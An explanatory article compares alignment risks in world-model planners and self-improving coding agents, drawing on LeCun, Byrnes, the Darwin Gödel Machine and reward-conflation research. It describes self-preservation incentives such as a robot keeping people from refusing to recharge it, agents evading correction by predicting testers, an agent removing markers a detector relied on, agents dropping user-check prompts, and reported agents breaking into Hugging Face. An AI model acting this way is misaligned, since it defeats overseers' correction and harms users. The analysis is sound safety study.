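# Do world-model-centric systems and self-improving coding agents pose different alignment problems?

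## What are the two kinds of system, and how does each work?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its builders and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and it can do so while its score on the official objective rises.

A *world-model-centric system* learns a simulator of its surroundings and searches over possible actions, using the simulator's predictions to choose between them. A *self-improving coding agent* is a language-model program that searches over versions of itself. It edits its own source code, runs the edited version on a real test, and keeps the edits that do well. The two designs turn a goal into behaviour differently, and that partly determines how each might go wrong. One system can do both, but each design is easier to understand alone.

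### What a world model predicts

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, describe it with two functions. One is an encoder:

$z_t = e(h_t)$

Here $h_t$ is the history, meaning everything the system has observed so far and every action it has taken, and $z_t$ is the *latent state*, a vector of numbers that stands for the current situation. The other function is a predictor, which takes the latent state and a candidate action $a_t$ and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state and the reward $r_t$:

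$p(z_{t+1}, r_t \mid z_t, a_t)$

The survey's full version adds the next observation, a safety cost and a marker for events such as the end of an episode. Feeding the predicted state back into the model with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and repeating this extends the chain of predictions, which is called a rollout.

The encoder takes a whole history because a single camera frame rarely shows the full state of the scene. For example, a box that has slid behind another box is still on the table, but the camera can't see it. The latent state is a learned summary of that history, and training only makes it good enough for particular predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe.

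The same survey distinguishes three uses for a predictor. The most direct is planning at decision time. A search procedure, the *planner*, proposes sequences of actions, runs each through the world model and picks the one with the best predicted result. The system keeps using the world model for as long as it operates.

Alternatively, developers can use the world model's imagined trajectories to train a policy, a network that maps situations directly to actions. The trained policy may never use the world model again, but it can retain the model's biases when it acts in the real world.

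Developers can also use a world model to evaluate other systems, without having it issue any actions. They might run a new driving policy through thousands of simulated junctions, or rank several candidate policies by their simulated results. The value of such a test depends on how well the simulated conditions cover the real ones and how independent the world model is of the system under test. If both learned from the same data, they may share blind spots.

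The best-known designs differ mainly in what their latent states have to predict. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, predicts only the rewards, values and promising moves that its tree search needs, and never reconstructs what it observes. Dreamer trains a policy and a value function on imagined latent trajectories. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) predict the latent state of the next observation instead of its pixels, with the aim, in the summary of the survey *World Models* (2026), of learning what is predictable and relevant rather than every detail. (Yann LeCun, who introduced JEPA, pairs it with a separate cost module that supplies the goal.)

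### One planning call, step by step

In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot arm moves boxes from a conveyor onto a shelf. It has a camera, a gripper and a latent world model, and an operator sets its task by supplying a photograph of how the shelf should look afterwards. This method is standard. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small JEPA, and in one of the paper's test tasks a simulated arm must pick up a cube and put it down at a target. The planner is the cross-entropy method, a sampling algorithm from the 1990s. With the paper's settings for the simulated arm, one planning call goes as follows.

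1. The encoder turns the current camera frame into a latent state $z_1$ and the goal photograph into a latent state $z_g$.
2. The planner samples 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which starts with mean zero and variance one. Each sequence has five blocks of five small movements, so it covers 25 timesteps.
3. The predictor rolls out every sequence from $z_1$, which yields 300 predicted final states $\hat{z}_H$.
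4. A *cost function*, the rule that scores predicted states (lower is better, so it is a reward with the sign reversed), ranks the sequences. Here it is the squared distance to the goal, $C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, the "elites".
5. The planner refits the Gaussian: the mean and variance of the elites become the new mean and variance.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, up to ten times in all. The mean of the last distribution is the plan.

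That makes up to 3,000 imagined futures for one plan. The arm then carries out the whole plan, and the system takes a new camera frame and plans again. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block across a plane, the planner runs up to 30 rounds, which makes up to 9,000 imagined futures per plan.

The ranking in step 4 uses only predicted states, so the real warehouse affects the calculation afterwards, through the next camera frame. The world model does not change during planning. The operator can swap the goal photograph and get different behaviour from the same weights, because Maes and colleagues trained the model on recorded observations and actions, without rewards or task labels.

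Maes and colleagues train their model on an objective with two terms. The first is the squared error between the predicted next latent state and the actual one. With that term alone, the encoder can map every frame to the same vector, which makes prediction perfect but the model useless. This failure, called collapse, is a small, harmless case of a system satisfying its stated objective in a way nobody wanted. To prevent this, the second term pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

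The cross-entropy method can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and it works poorly when there are many action dimensions to sample. Rollout errors also build up with every predicted step, so these planners plan only a short way ahead and replan often.

The nearest published match to the invented warehouse arm is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, which put this kind of planner on real Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The researchers froze an encoder that had learned from over a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of unlabelled robot footage, including failures. The real arms took their goals as photographs, as the invented one does. Unlike the simulated arm, they carried out only the first action of each plan before replanning, and each action took 16 seconds to compute.

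The arms reached a target position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and grasped a box in 25%. When the researchers also supplied two intermediate photographs (one of the object in the gripper, one of it near its destination), the arms completed the pick-and-place task in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. These rates come from ten trials per laboratory, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The researchers also capped each movement at about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training data, and tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. The design works on physical robots, but a warehouse would want a system that is faster and easier to set up.

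### A program that edits itself

A self-improving coding agent might be built to repair software. It receives a bug report and a code repository, explores the repository, edits some files and submits a patch. Occasionally it works on its own code instead, to fix a weakness in how it repairs software. For example, its file editor might only overwrite whole files, when it would do better with one that replaces single lines. The agent then writes that editor, and its next version uses it.

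*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, $A = (\theta, \Sigma)$. Here $\theta$ is the language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and $\Sigma$ is the *scaffold*, the ordinary program around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can improve by changing either one. Editing the scaffold is quick and fairly easy to undo, and it produces text that a person can read. Training new weights is slower and more expensive, and it changes behaviour broadly in ways that a person can't see in a diff. Most of the self-improving coding agents in the literature edit only the scaffold, so "the agent rewrote itself" usually means that a fixed language model rewrote a few thousand lines of the Python around it.

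The standard example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a practical relative of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove such things about a language-model agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, a command line and a crude file editor, and repeats a loop that adds descendants of that agent to an archive.

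The loop begins by choosing a parent from the archive, where each agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight $w = s \times h$. The factor $s = 1/(1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)})$ rises with the agent's benchmark score $\alpha$, and the factor $h = 1/(1+n)$ falls with the number $n$ of working children it already has. A weak agent with few children can therefore be about as likely to be chosen as a stronger agent with many. For example, an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no working children gets a weight of 0.047, while one that solves half its tasks and has nine gets 0.05.

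Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement, written as a bug report. The prompt also contains the benchmark's private tests for that task, which the agent cannot access while it works. Including these tests could encourage hard-coded answers, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of them.

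The parent then receives the report and implements the change in a copy of its own codebase. One edit in the best agent's lineage made the agent inspect its patch before submission and try again if the patch was empty or changed only test files. Other edits gave the agent a finer-grained file editor, or had it produce several solutions and use another model to pick the best.

The new agent goes to the *grader*, which is whatever scores an agent's work or a new version of the agent. Here the grader is a benchmark, either SWE-bench (a set of real issues from open-source Python projects) or Polyglot (a set of programming exercises in several languages). Because testing is expensive, each new agent starts with ten tasks, and only agents that still function go on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, the top performers then get another 140.

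Finally, the system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. On SWE-bench, about half of the new agents met both conditions. An agent's score doesn't affect admission, only later parent selection. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage.

After 80 rounds of this, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. That comparison used subsets of at most 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

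In a control experiment without the archive, where each agent could only build on the latest working version, SWE-bench performance reached only 23.0%. In another, which kept the archive but had the original agent make every edit, it reached 39.0%. So the original agent's edits combined with a good search procedure account for 19 of the 30 points gained, and the remaining 11 came from improved agents making better edits. This self-improvement makes the design interesting, but it is still some way from a runaway process.

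### What the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change

The system rewrote its tools, prompts and workflow. The language models stayed frozen, and the benchmark that scored the agents was fixed. The system also could not change the rules for admission to the archive or the formula for choosing parents, because both were outside the code that the agents edited. A follow-up paper, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adds that the system could not change the step that wrote the improvement instructions, which was handcrafted.

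These limits capped the system's progress but also kept parts of it under human control. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits, yet still warned that edits chosen purely for benchmark performance could introduce behaviour "misaligned with human intentions" even as the score improved. A fixed grader is therefore reassuring only to the extent that it measures the right thing.

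### Later systems

Several groups have since improved on the 2025 result, mostly by changing how the search works. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several of these efforts. It also lists the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which dates from about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine and raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, with a correlation of 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses parents by pooling the test results of an agent's whole family line, which raised the correlation to 0.778. Starting from the same agent, which scored 40%, it reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of only two of the 60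 tasks. The saving in computation is clearer, since it used 517 allocated processor-hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expands the evidence available for each edit. Earlier systems gave the editing agent the record of one failure. This system can also provide the records of one agent on two tasks, or of two agents from different lineages on the same task, so that the editing agent can distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. On Polyglot, it raised an agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel method reached 77.9% with the same budget.

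*Hyperagents* makes the fixed instruction-writing step editable by merging the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the edits into one fully editable program. The gain on coding was about the same as before, but the system also worked for tasks such as predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, where the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine made no progress. The language model and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did parent selection in the main experiments.

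| System | Source | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Zhang and colleagues | Polyglot, full | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Hyperagents | Zhang and colleagues | Polyglot, full | 8.4% | 26.7% |
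| Mendel Gödel Machine | Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Liu and colleagues | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Each row shows the gain from scaffold edits alone, with the model held constant. The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the systems used different language models and different starting agents, and a stronger model raises both the "before" and "after" scores.

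Those gains often carry over to other models. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a scaffold that had evolved around Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and it scored 75.0% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 45.0% in the original scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over less consistently. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its best SWE-bench agent went from 19.0% to 59.5%, but its best Polyglot agent gained barely a point.

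### Where each kind stands in late 2026

The predictors in world-model systems have changed a good deal since 2025, but the planning loop above has changed much less and is still current. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) adds touch sensing to camera input and uses the cross-entropy method to plan on a real robot. *DexLatentWorld* (November 2026) represents the scene as particles moving in three dimensions and can control dexterous hands. Its planner also samples candidate plans, refits to the best ones, and replans after executing the first part of each plan.

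Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, but the systems in the table are still benchmark experiments. Liu and colleagues ran theirs in containers with no network access and want a new safety review before anyone loosens the restrictions on such an agent. *Hyperagents* reports that improvements to the editing process carried over from one domain to another, but states that this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

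Newer systems can also change some of the parts that earlier ones kept fixed. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score, and the objective can change between epochs but not within one. *SIA* (2026) updates the model's weights as well as the scaffold. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (November 2026), the model edits its own weights by writing code. It reads its own answers to 500 problems, then writes eight programs in separate sessions, each of which builds a small add-on to the weights. The system tests all eight add-ons on a hidden set of 500 other problems and merges the one with the largest gain, if there is any gain. The merged model becomes the next editor.

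## Where does each system's goal come from, and how can it be stated wrongly?

A planner's only goal is its cost function, which somebody has to write or train. A coding agent gets its goal from the values trained into its language model, the instruction it receives, and the grader used to select which versions are kept. The best-known plan for building a goal into a world-model-centric system comes from Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner behind JEPA, who now chairs AMI Labs. Its safety case has also drawn more detailed criticism than any other plan's.

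### LeCun's cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent that acts to minimise a single number, its "energy" or discomfort. The energy of a state $s$ has two parts:

$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s)$

The $IC$ terms are the *intrinsic cost*. Engineers hard-wire them, and neither training nor outsiders may change them afterwards. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that penalise excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and a low battery. He also suggests drives that should help it learn or get along with people, such as curiosity, enjoyment of praise and a dislike of human pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a penalty for breaking hard-coded behavioural constraints.

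The $TC$ terms are the *critic*, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. A memory stores past states with their times and intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared difference $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$ between the critic's output for the state at time $\tau$ and the intrinsic cost recorded $\delta$ steps later. With a good critic, the planner doesn't have to simulate far into the future. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) treats changes in the critic as the machine's counterpart of culture, norms and the influence of other people.

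A module called the *configurator* sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task, which lets one robot both stack boxes and sweep the floor. LeCun warns that if the configurator could modify the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, the agent's basic drives, including the terms that serve as safety guardrails, might become hard to control. He therefore suggests simple reweighting for the intrinsic cost and more flexible changes for the critic. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals.

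The guardrails have a larger role in LeCun's later lectures. In the slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way. As a formula:

$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_t G(\hat{s}_t)$

### The case that this makes a system steerable

LeCun argues that fine-tuning a language model makes bad output less likely, but a clever prompt can still produce it. A planner with guardrails predicts the consequences of an action before taking it, and rejects actions whose consequences score badly. The lecture slides describe such systems as controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning", and suggest that guardrails can make them "safe by construction". LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. On this view, people will choose the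 system's goals, and it won't have a drive for power unless somebody builds one in.

Changing the warehouse arm's goal takes only a new photograph, whereas a coding agent's goal is not as cleanly separated from the rest of the system.

The guardrail term $G$ has to detect danger in the outcomes the world model predicts, and someone has to decide how much each danger counts. If the planner minimises a plain sum of the task and guardrail terms, a large enough improvement on the task can outweigh a violation. For example, if brushing past a worker adds 5 to the sum and taking a detour adds 6, the planner brushes past the worker. Engineers can prevent this by making the guardrail a hard limit and rejecting every plan that breaks it, but they still have to define what counts as breaking it.

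In October 2026, LeCun made a related point about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later that month, he told an audience in Seoul that future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He admitted that this would not be simple but called it an engineering problem, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site.

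If LeCun is right about the agents, somebody stated their goal wrongly: the task presumably wasn't meant to include breaking into another company's systems, but the agents did so anyway. OpenAI should have had a better sandbox, which would have limited the damage but not corrected the request. A planner that minimises a cost function also does exactly what it has been asked to do, and it has even less information for working out what the request left out.

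### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning this type of agent, agrees that LeCun's architecture might lead to very capable AI. But he argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost to make such an AI controllable or kind.

LeCun mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives. A robot penalized for a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. One penalized for pain has a reason to prevent people from hurting it, and one with a curiosity drive has a reason to secure a supply of new experiences without needing permission. These are examples of *instrumental convergence*, in which many different final goals make the same means useful, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping one's goals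 unchanged. This can happen without any desire to dominate, so LeCun's point about intelligence and dominance doesn't answer this concern.

Removing those three drives wouldn't be enough. Byrnes thinks that curiosity may be essential for such an AI to learn at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives.

How much this matters depends on what the system can predict. The warehouse arm plans 25 timesteps ahead in a model of boxes and a gripper, so it can't represent an operator's decision to recharge it, let alone a way to influence that decision. Byrnes is writing about systems that can model people and plan over months, the kind LeCun hopes to build.

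Perhaps other drives could outweigh the dangerous ones, as kindness often outweighs selfishness in people. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about such drives, so Byrnes has to guess how they would be implemented. In his version, paid workers watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby people are experiencing joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

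This score could be very high for a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for the drugs. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely and sees no strong reason to believe it wouldn't happen, though he doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily pursue this exact outcome.

The learned score has to generalise in two places. The frozen network must give sensible ratings to scenes unlike any the workers rated, and the critic must predict those ratings for plans unlike any the robot has tried. Either can fail on its own. For example, the critic might predict the wrong rating for an unfamiliar plan even if the network would have rated the plan's outcome correctly.

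Ordinary machine learning systems also make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but here the planner searches for actions with unusually low cost, and an action can have unusually low cost because the score or the critic is wrong about it. Byrnes imagines an AI that finds films of happy people satisfying, edits its own, and discovers a texture that makes the welfare score shoot up. With the critic, the AI looks through an enormous range of possible plans and settles on a bizarre one that the critic has wrongly marked as wonderful. (The world model's own errors are a further target for the same search.)

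Byrnes tested none of this, and much of it concerns his own reconstruction. But LeCun's 2024 slides list learning cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the "problems to solve", so the two largely agree about what is missing. They disagree about how dangerous it is to look for solutions by experiment. LeCun proposes to solve alignment through trial and error in sandboxes, and he compares designing objectives to making laws. Byrnes would stop work on the architecture until someone had a credible answer.

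### Would more modules repair it?

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) tries to repair the design of H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of JEPA at the centre of LeCun's proposal. He adds a module called the Altruism Controller, which records how much of a plan's score usually comes from concern for people and how much from practical considerations such as power, resources and interest. The normal mix depends on the context, so practical considerations should dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, but people's happiness should count for more when it plans a whole day among them. If practical considerations dominate a plan much more than usual, or if the situation is completely new, the controller triggers replanning at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the planner.

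Leventov also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. He points out that people disagree about these subjects, and isn't sure a network could learn them this way. A commenter on the post sets the disagreement aside by supposing that only one person's opinion matters, but still can't see, even vaguely, what code to write.

The controller could catch a robot that had started hoarding batteries, but it would do much less about the heroin ward. It measures concern for people by the welfare score, which is excellent for the ward, so it would rate the plan as unusually altruistic. Leventov concedes that the module could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, and replies that training language models on human feedback isn't provably safe either. That's true, but Byrnes asked for a strong reason to expect a good result, which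 is a lower standard than proof.

### A reward that adapts to its user

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a more flexible kind of goal. They predict that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of human data. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, which a neural network would choose and combine to suit the user. If the user wanted to get fitter, the agent's reward might be based on their heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and those reports would gradually correct the reward.

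Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raises much the same objection. An agent could increase the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker or, if powerful enough, by forcing the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting satisfaction.

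Silver answered on a podcast that a system with human well-being as its overall goal would notice people's distress and change course before it paved the world with paperclips. He added that this would take a great deal of research. Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture of measurements in the reward only helps if some mixture is safe. He describes a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which the network can put different weights on a hundred measurements, but every resulting reward would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

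The word "powerful" is essential to that claim. A fitness app that recommends too much running is easy to correct, and Byrnes accepts that today's approach of watching an agent, switching it off and changing its reward works well and will for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it. By then, good behaviour during testing might mean only that the agent had predicted what the testers would do. This is also his answer to LeCun's trial-and-error approach. Their main disagreement is over whether developers will learn to write safe objectives before they build agents that can evade correction.

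One possible fix is to give the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness in the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this would reduce the incentive to seize control. But it would also rule out the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### What does a cost refer to?

Writing a guardrail is hard even if everyone agrees on what it should prevent. None of the numbers in the warehouse arm's latent state has a label such as "person" or "fragile". An engineer who wants to penalize the arm for moving towards a worker's hand must first find the pattern of numbers that corresponds to hands, if there is one. Alignment researchers call this the *pointing problem*, or ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world.

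The obvious way to build the guardrail is to collect frames with and without hands, label them, and train a small classifier on their latent states. The guardrail is then another learned score, which can be wrong about unfamiliar scenes. The latent state might also contain no information about whether a hand is present.

Retraining can also break a guardrail, even if the model predicts as well as before. Suppose engineers retrain the warehouse arm's model and the new latent states are the old ones rotated, so that $z' = Qz$ for some rotation $Q$. If the predictor rotates to match, its errors stay the same size, because rotations preserve distances. The Gaussian spread that the second training term encourages is also the same in every direction, so the training objective doesn't favor either version. But a guardrail that computed $w \cdot z$ now computes $w \cdot Qz$, which may have nothing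 to do with hands.

This is a difficulty for LeCun's design, in which the intrinsic cost is immutable but the perception module that supplies its input keeps learning. Changes in that module can change what the cost measures, even though its formula stays fixed. Engineers could refit the guardrail after each round of training, but then it wouldn't be immutable. They could instead freeze the encoder, as the V-JEPA 2 researchers did, but then the system couldn't learn to perceive anything new.

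Cost terms based on dedicated sensors avoid much of this trouble. A battery gauge measures charge whatever the latent state looks like, although the world model still has to predict future readings. The terms about the robot's own condition, which Byrnes worries about, are therefore the easiest to specify, and the terms about people are the hardest.

The operator specifies the goal by showing an example photograph and never has to know which numbers stand for a box on a shelf, because the encoder computes them from the photograph. Rotating the latent space by $Q$ doesn't change the distance to the goal, provided that the new encoder processes the photograph again, since $\lVert Q\hat{z}_H - Qz_g \rVert = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert$.

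But the photograph shows only how things should look at the end, and the arm's cost doesn't depend on any earlier state. A plan that swings a box through the place where a worker is standing has the same cost as one that goes around the worker, if both put the box on the shelf. The cost also omits whatever the camera can't see, such as crushed contents or a second box pushed off the far side of the shelf. It doesn't specify when the arm should stop and ask for help.

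The photograph also includes details the operator doesn't care about. If a roll of tape was on the shelf when the operator took the photograph, a shelf without the tape is a slightly worse match. The distance weights each difference by how far it moves the latent vector, regardless of how much it matters to the operator. These problems matter little in a laboratory with a slow arm and one cup on the table, but in a busy warehouse somebody would have to add the missing terms, and each would need its own pointer into the latent state.

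### Three sources of a coding agent's goal

A coding agent usually starts from a request in ordinary language. Suppose a bug report says that customers can't log in if their email address contains a plus sign. The agent could fix the faulty check, or it could delete the check so that the site accepts any text as an address. Both changes make the reported problem go away, and both pass the hidden tests if those tests only try addresses with plus signs.

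The instruction and the grader therefore allow the bad fix, leaving the language model's training as the safeguard against it. The model is trained on human writing, including code reviews in which programmers complain about such fixes, and developers then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. This training gives it some information about what a person who files a bug report wants, and some tendency to act on it.

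Byrnes's 2025 essay explains how language models and reinforcement learning agents learn different things from observing people. In pretraining, a language model that sees a person write a certain word in a certain context becomes more likely to write that word itself, so it picks up human habits along with human knowledge. A reinforcement learning agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns that queues lead to ice cream, but this doesn't make it inclined to wait its turn. Byrnes therefore treats the apparent niceness of language models as real, though limited, evidence about them, and says that similar niceness in the agents Silver and Sutton describe would be almost no evidence at all.

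Human text also makes pointing easier. An engineer can write "don't change customer data" and rely on the model having learned from people what those words usually cover. Its understanding may still go wrong in unusual cases, but a sentence is a much better starting point than an unlabelled vector. The drawback is that human text also contains plenty of cheating and sabotage. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks as another weakness, and warns that heavier reinforcement learning after pretraining has brought small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour. (Whether such training can leave a model with reward itself as its goal is a separate matter.)

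Selection rewards only the benchmark score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, raising an agent's score from 50% to 55% multiplies its selection weight by about 1.24 if its number of children stays the same. The increase is the same whether the five points came from a better file editor or from deleting a prompt that told the agent to check with the user before removing files. If checking takes time and the benchmark has no users, agents that skip the check will tend to score slightly better and leave more descendants, even if nobody wants careless agents. One agent in those experiments scored well by removing the markers that a detector relied on, which is tampering as well as a sign of a poor objective.

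How far selection can change a model's values depends on which parts of the system the agent can edit. When only the scaffold changes, the language model keeps its trained values, and selection can only alter the prompts and workflow that bring them out or suppress them. Systems such as SIA and Recursive Self-Editing also change the weights, so selection can change the values themselves.

A self-improving coding agent therefore starts with a lot of human common sense, though optimizing for its grader's score may weaken it. The warehouse arm's designers have to include everything they need in the cost function, because the arm starts without any common sense.

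### Treating means as ends

People who write or teach a reward often give some credit for progress as well as for the result, and this seemingly harmless mistake can ruin either kind of goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a little such credit can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1, and the *terminal goal* gives a large reward $M$. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching the instrumental goal. It can stay there for any number of steps or move on to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

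Take $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns a reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the designers give the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a good sign. The full cycle now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal forever earns 5 per step, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

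The general result uses the *value* of a state, $V_*(s)$, which measures how much reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to its long-run average. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates reward and value if, after shifting and scaling, it is a mixture of the two:

$c\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$

Here $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. If $\beta$ has a fixed minimum, however small, the agent that maximises $\hat{r}$ gets the worst possible true reward once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

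Learning the reward from people doesn't avoid the problem. A common method is to show someone two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers, assuming that people judge only what happens in the clips. But people also consider where each clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, then with single-step clips and unlimited data, the method learns the value function in place of the reward. Longer clips give a mixture of the two. They cite a real example, an agent that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward of this kind. It climbed a ladder on the way to the key it needed and stayed on the top rung.

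The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect their definition to be too strict for most real cases. They identify two warning signs: the best states are hard to revisit, and the agent can linger in promising but unrewarding states. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to reward progress safely, without changing which policies are best.

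LeCun's architecture, as written in his 2022 paper, comes close to this mistake. The intrinsic cost corresponds to reward and the critic to value, with the signs reversed. The architecture adds the two for each predicted state, then sums over the whole plan. With equal weights and an accurate critic, this is roughly a mixture with $\beta = 1/2$. Planners in control engineering usually apply a value estimate only to the last state, where it stands in for costs beyond the planning horizon. A builder could easily do the same here.

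SWE-bench largely avoids the mistake by scoring only finished patches, with no credit for intermediate steps. Developers are most tempted to add partial credit when agents rarely succeed, because it lets them select among agents that fail. But if a grader awarded a point for each new test, for example, an agent could keep writing tests and collecting points without ever fixing the bug.

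## What goes wrong when a planner searches an imperfect world model?

A planner applies its cost function to predicted states, and some predictions are wrong. The warehouse arm could therefore do something its designers didn't want, even if they had specified exactly what they wanted. Among 3,000 predicted futures, one can rank first because the plan is good or because the world model overestimates how well it would work, and the planner has no way to distinguish the two cases. *Model exploitation* means choosing behaviour that looks better in the world model but is worse in reality.

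### The dreamed game

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with the 2026 survey. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for a scene from the video game *Doom* without letting it play the game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and used them to train a world model to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. They then trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the model's predictions, which they called a dream.

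In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball did start to form, the agent moved to make it vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that players of the real game can't extinguish fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such tricks were easier to find because the controller's inputs included the world model's hidden state, which is a bit like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

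They addressed this by having the world model sample the next state randomly from a distribution it predicted. A setting called the temperature controlled how widely it sampled.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

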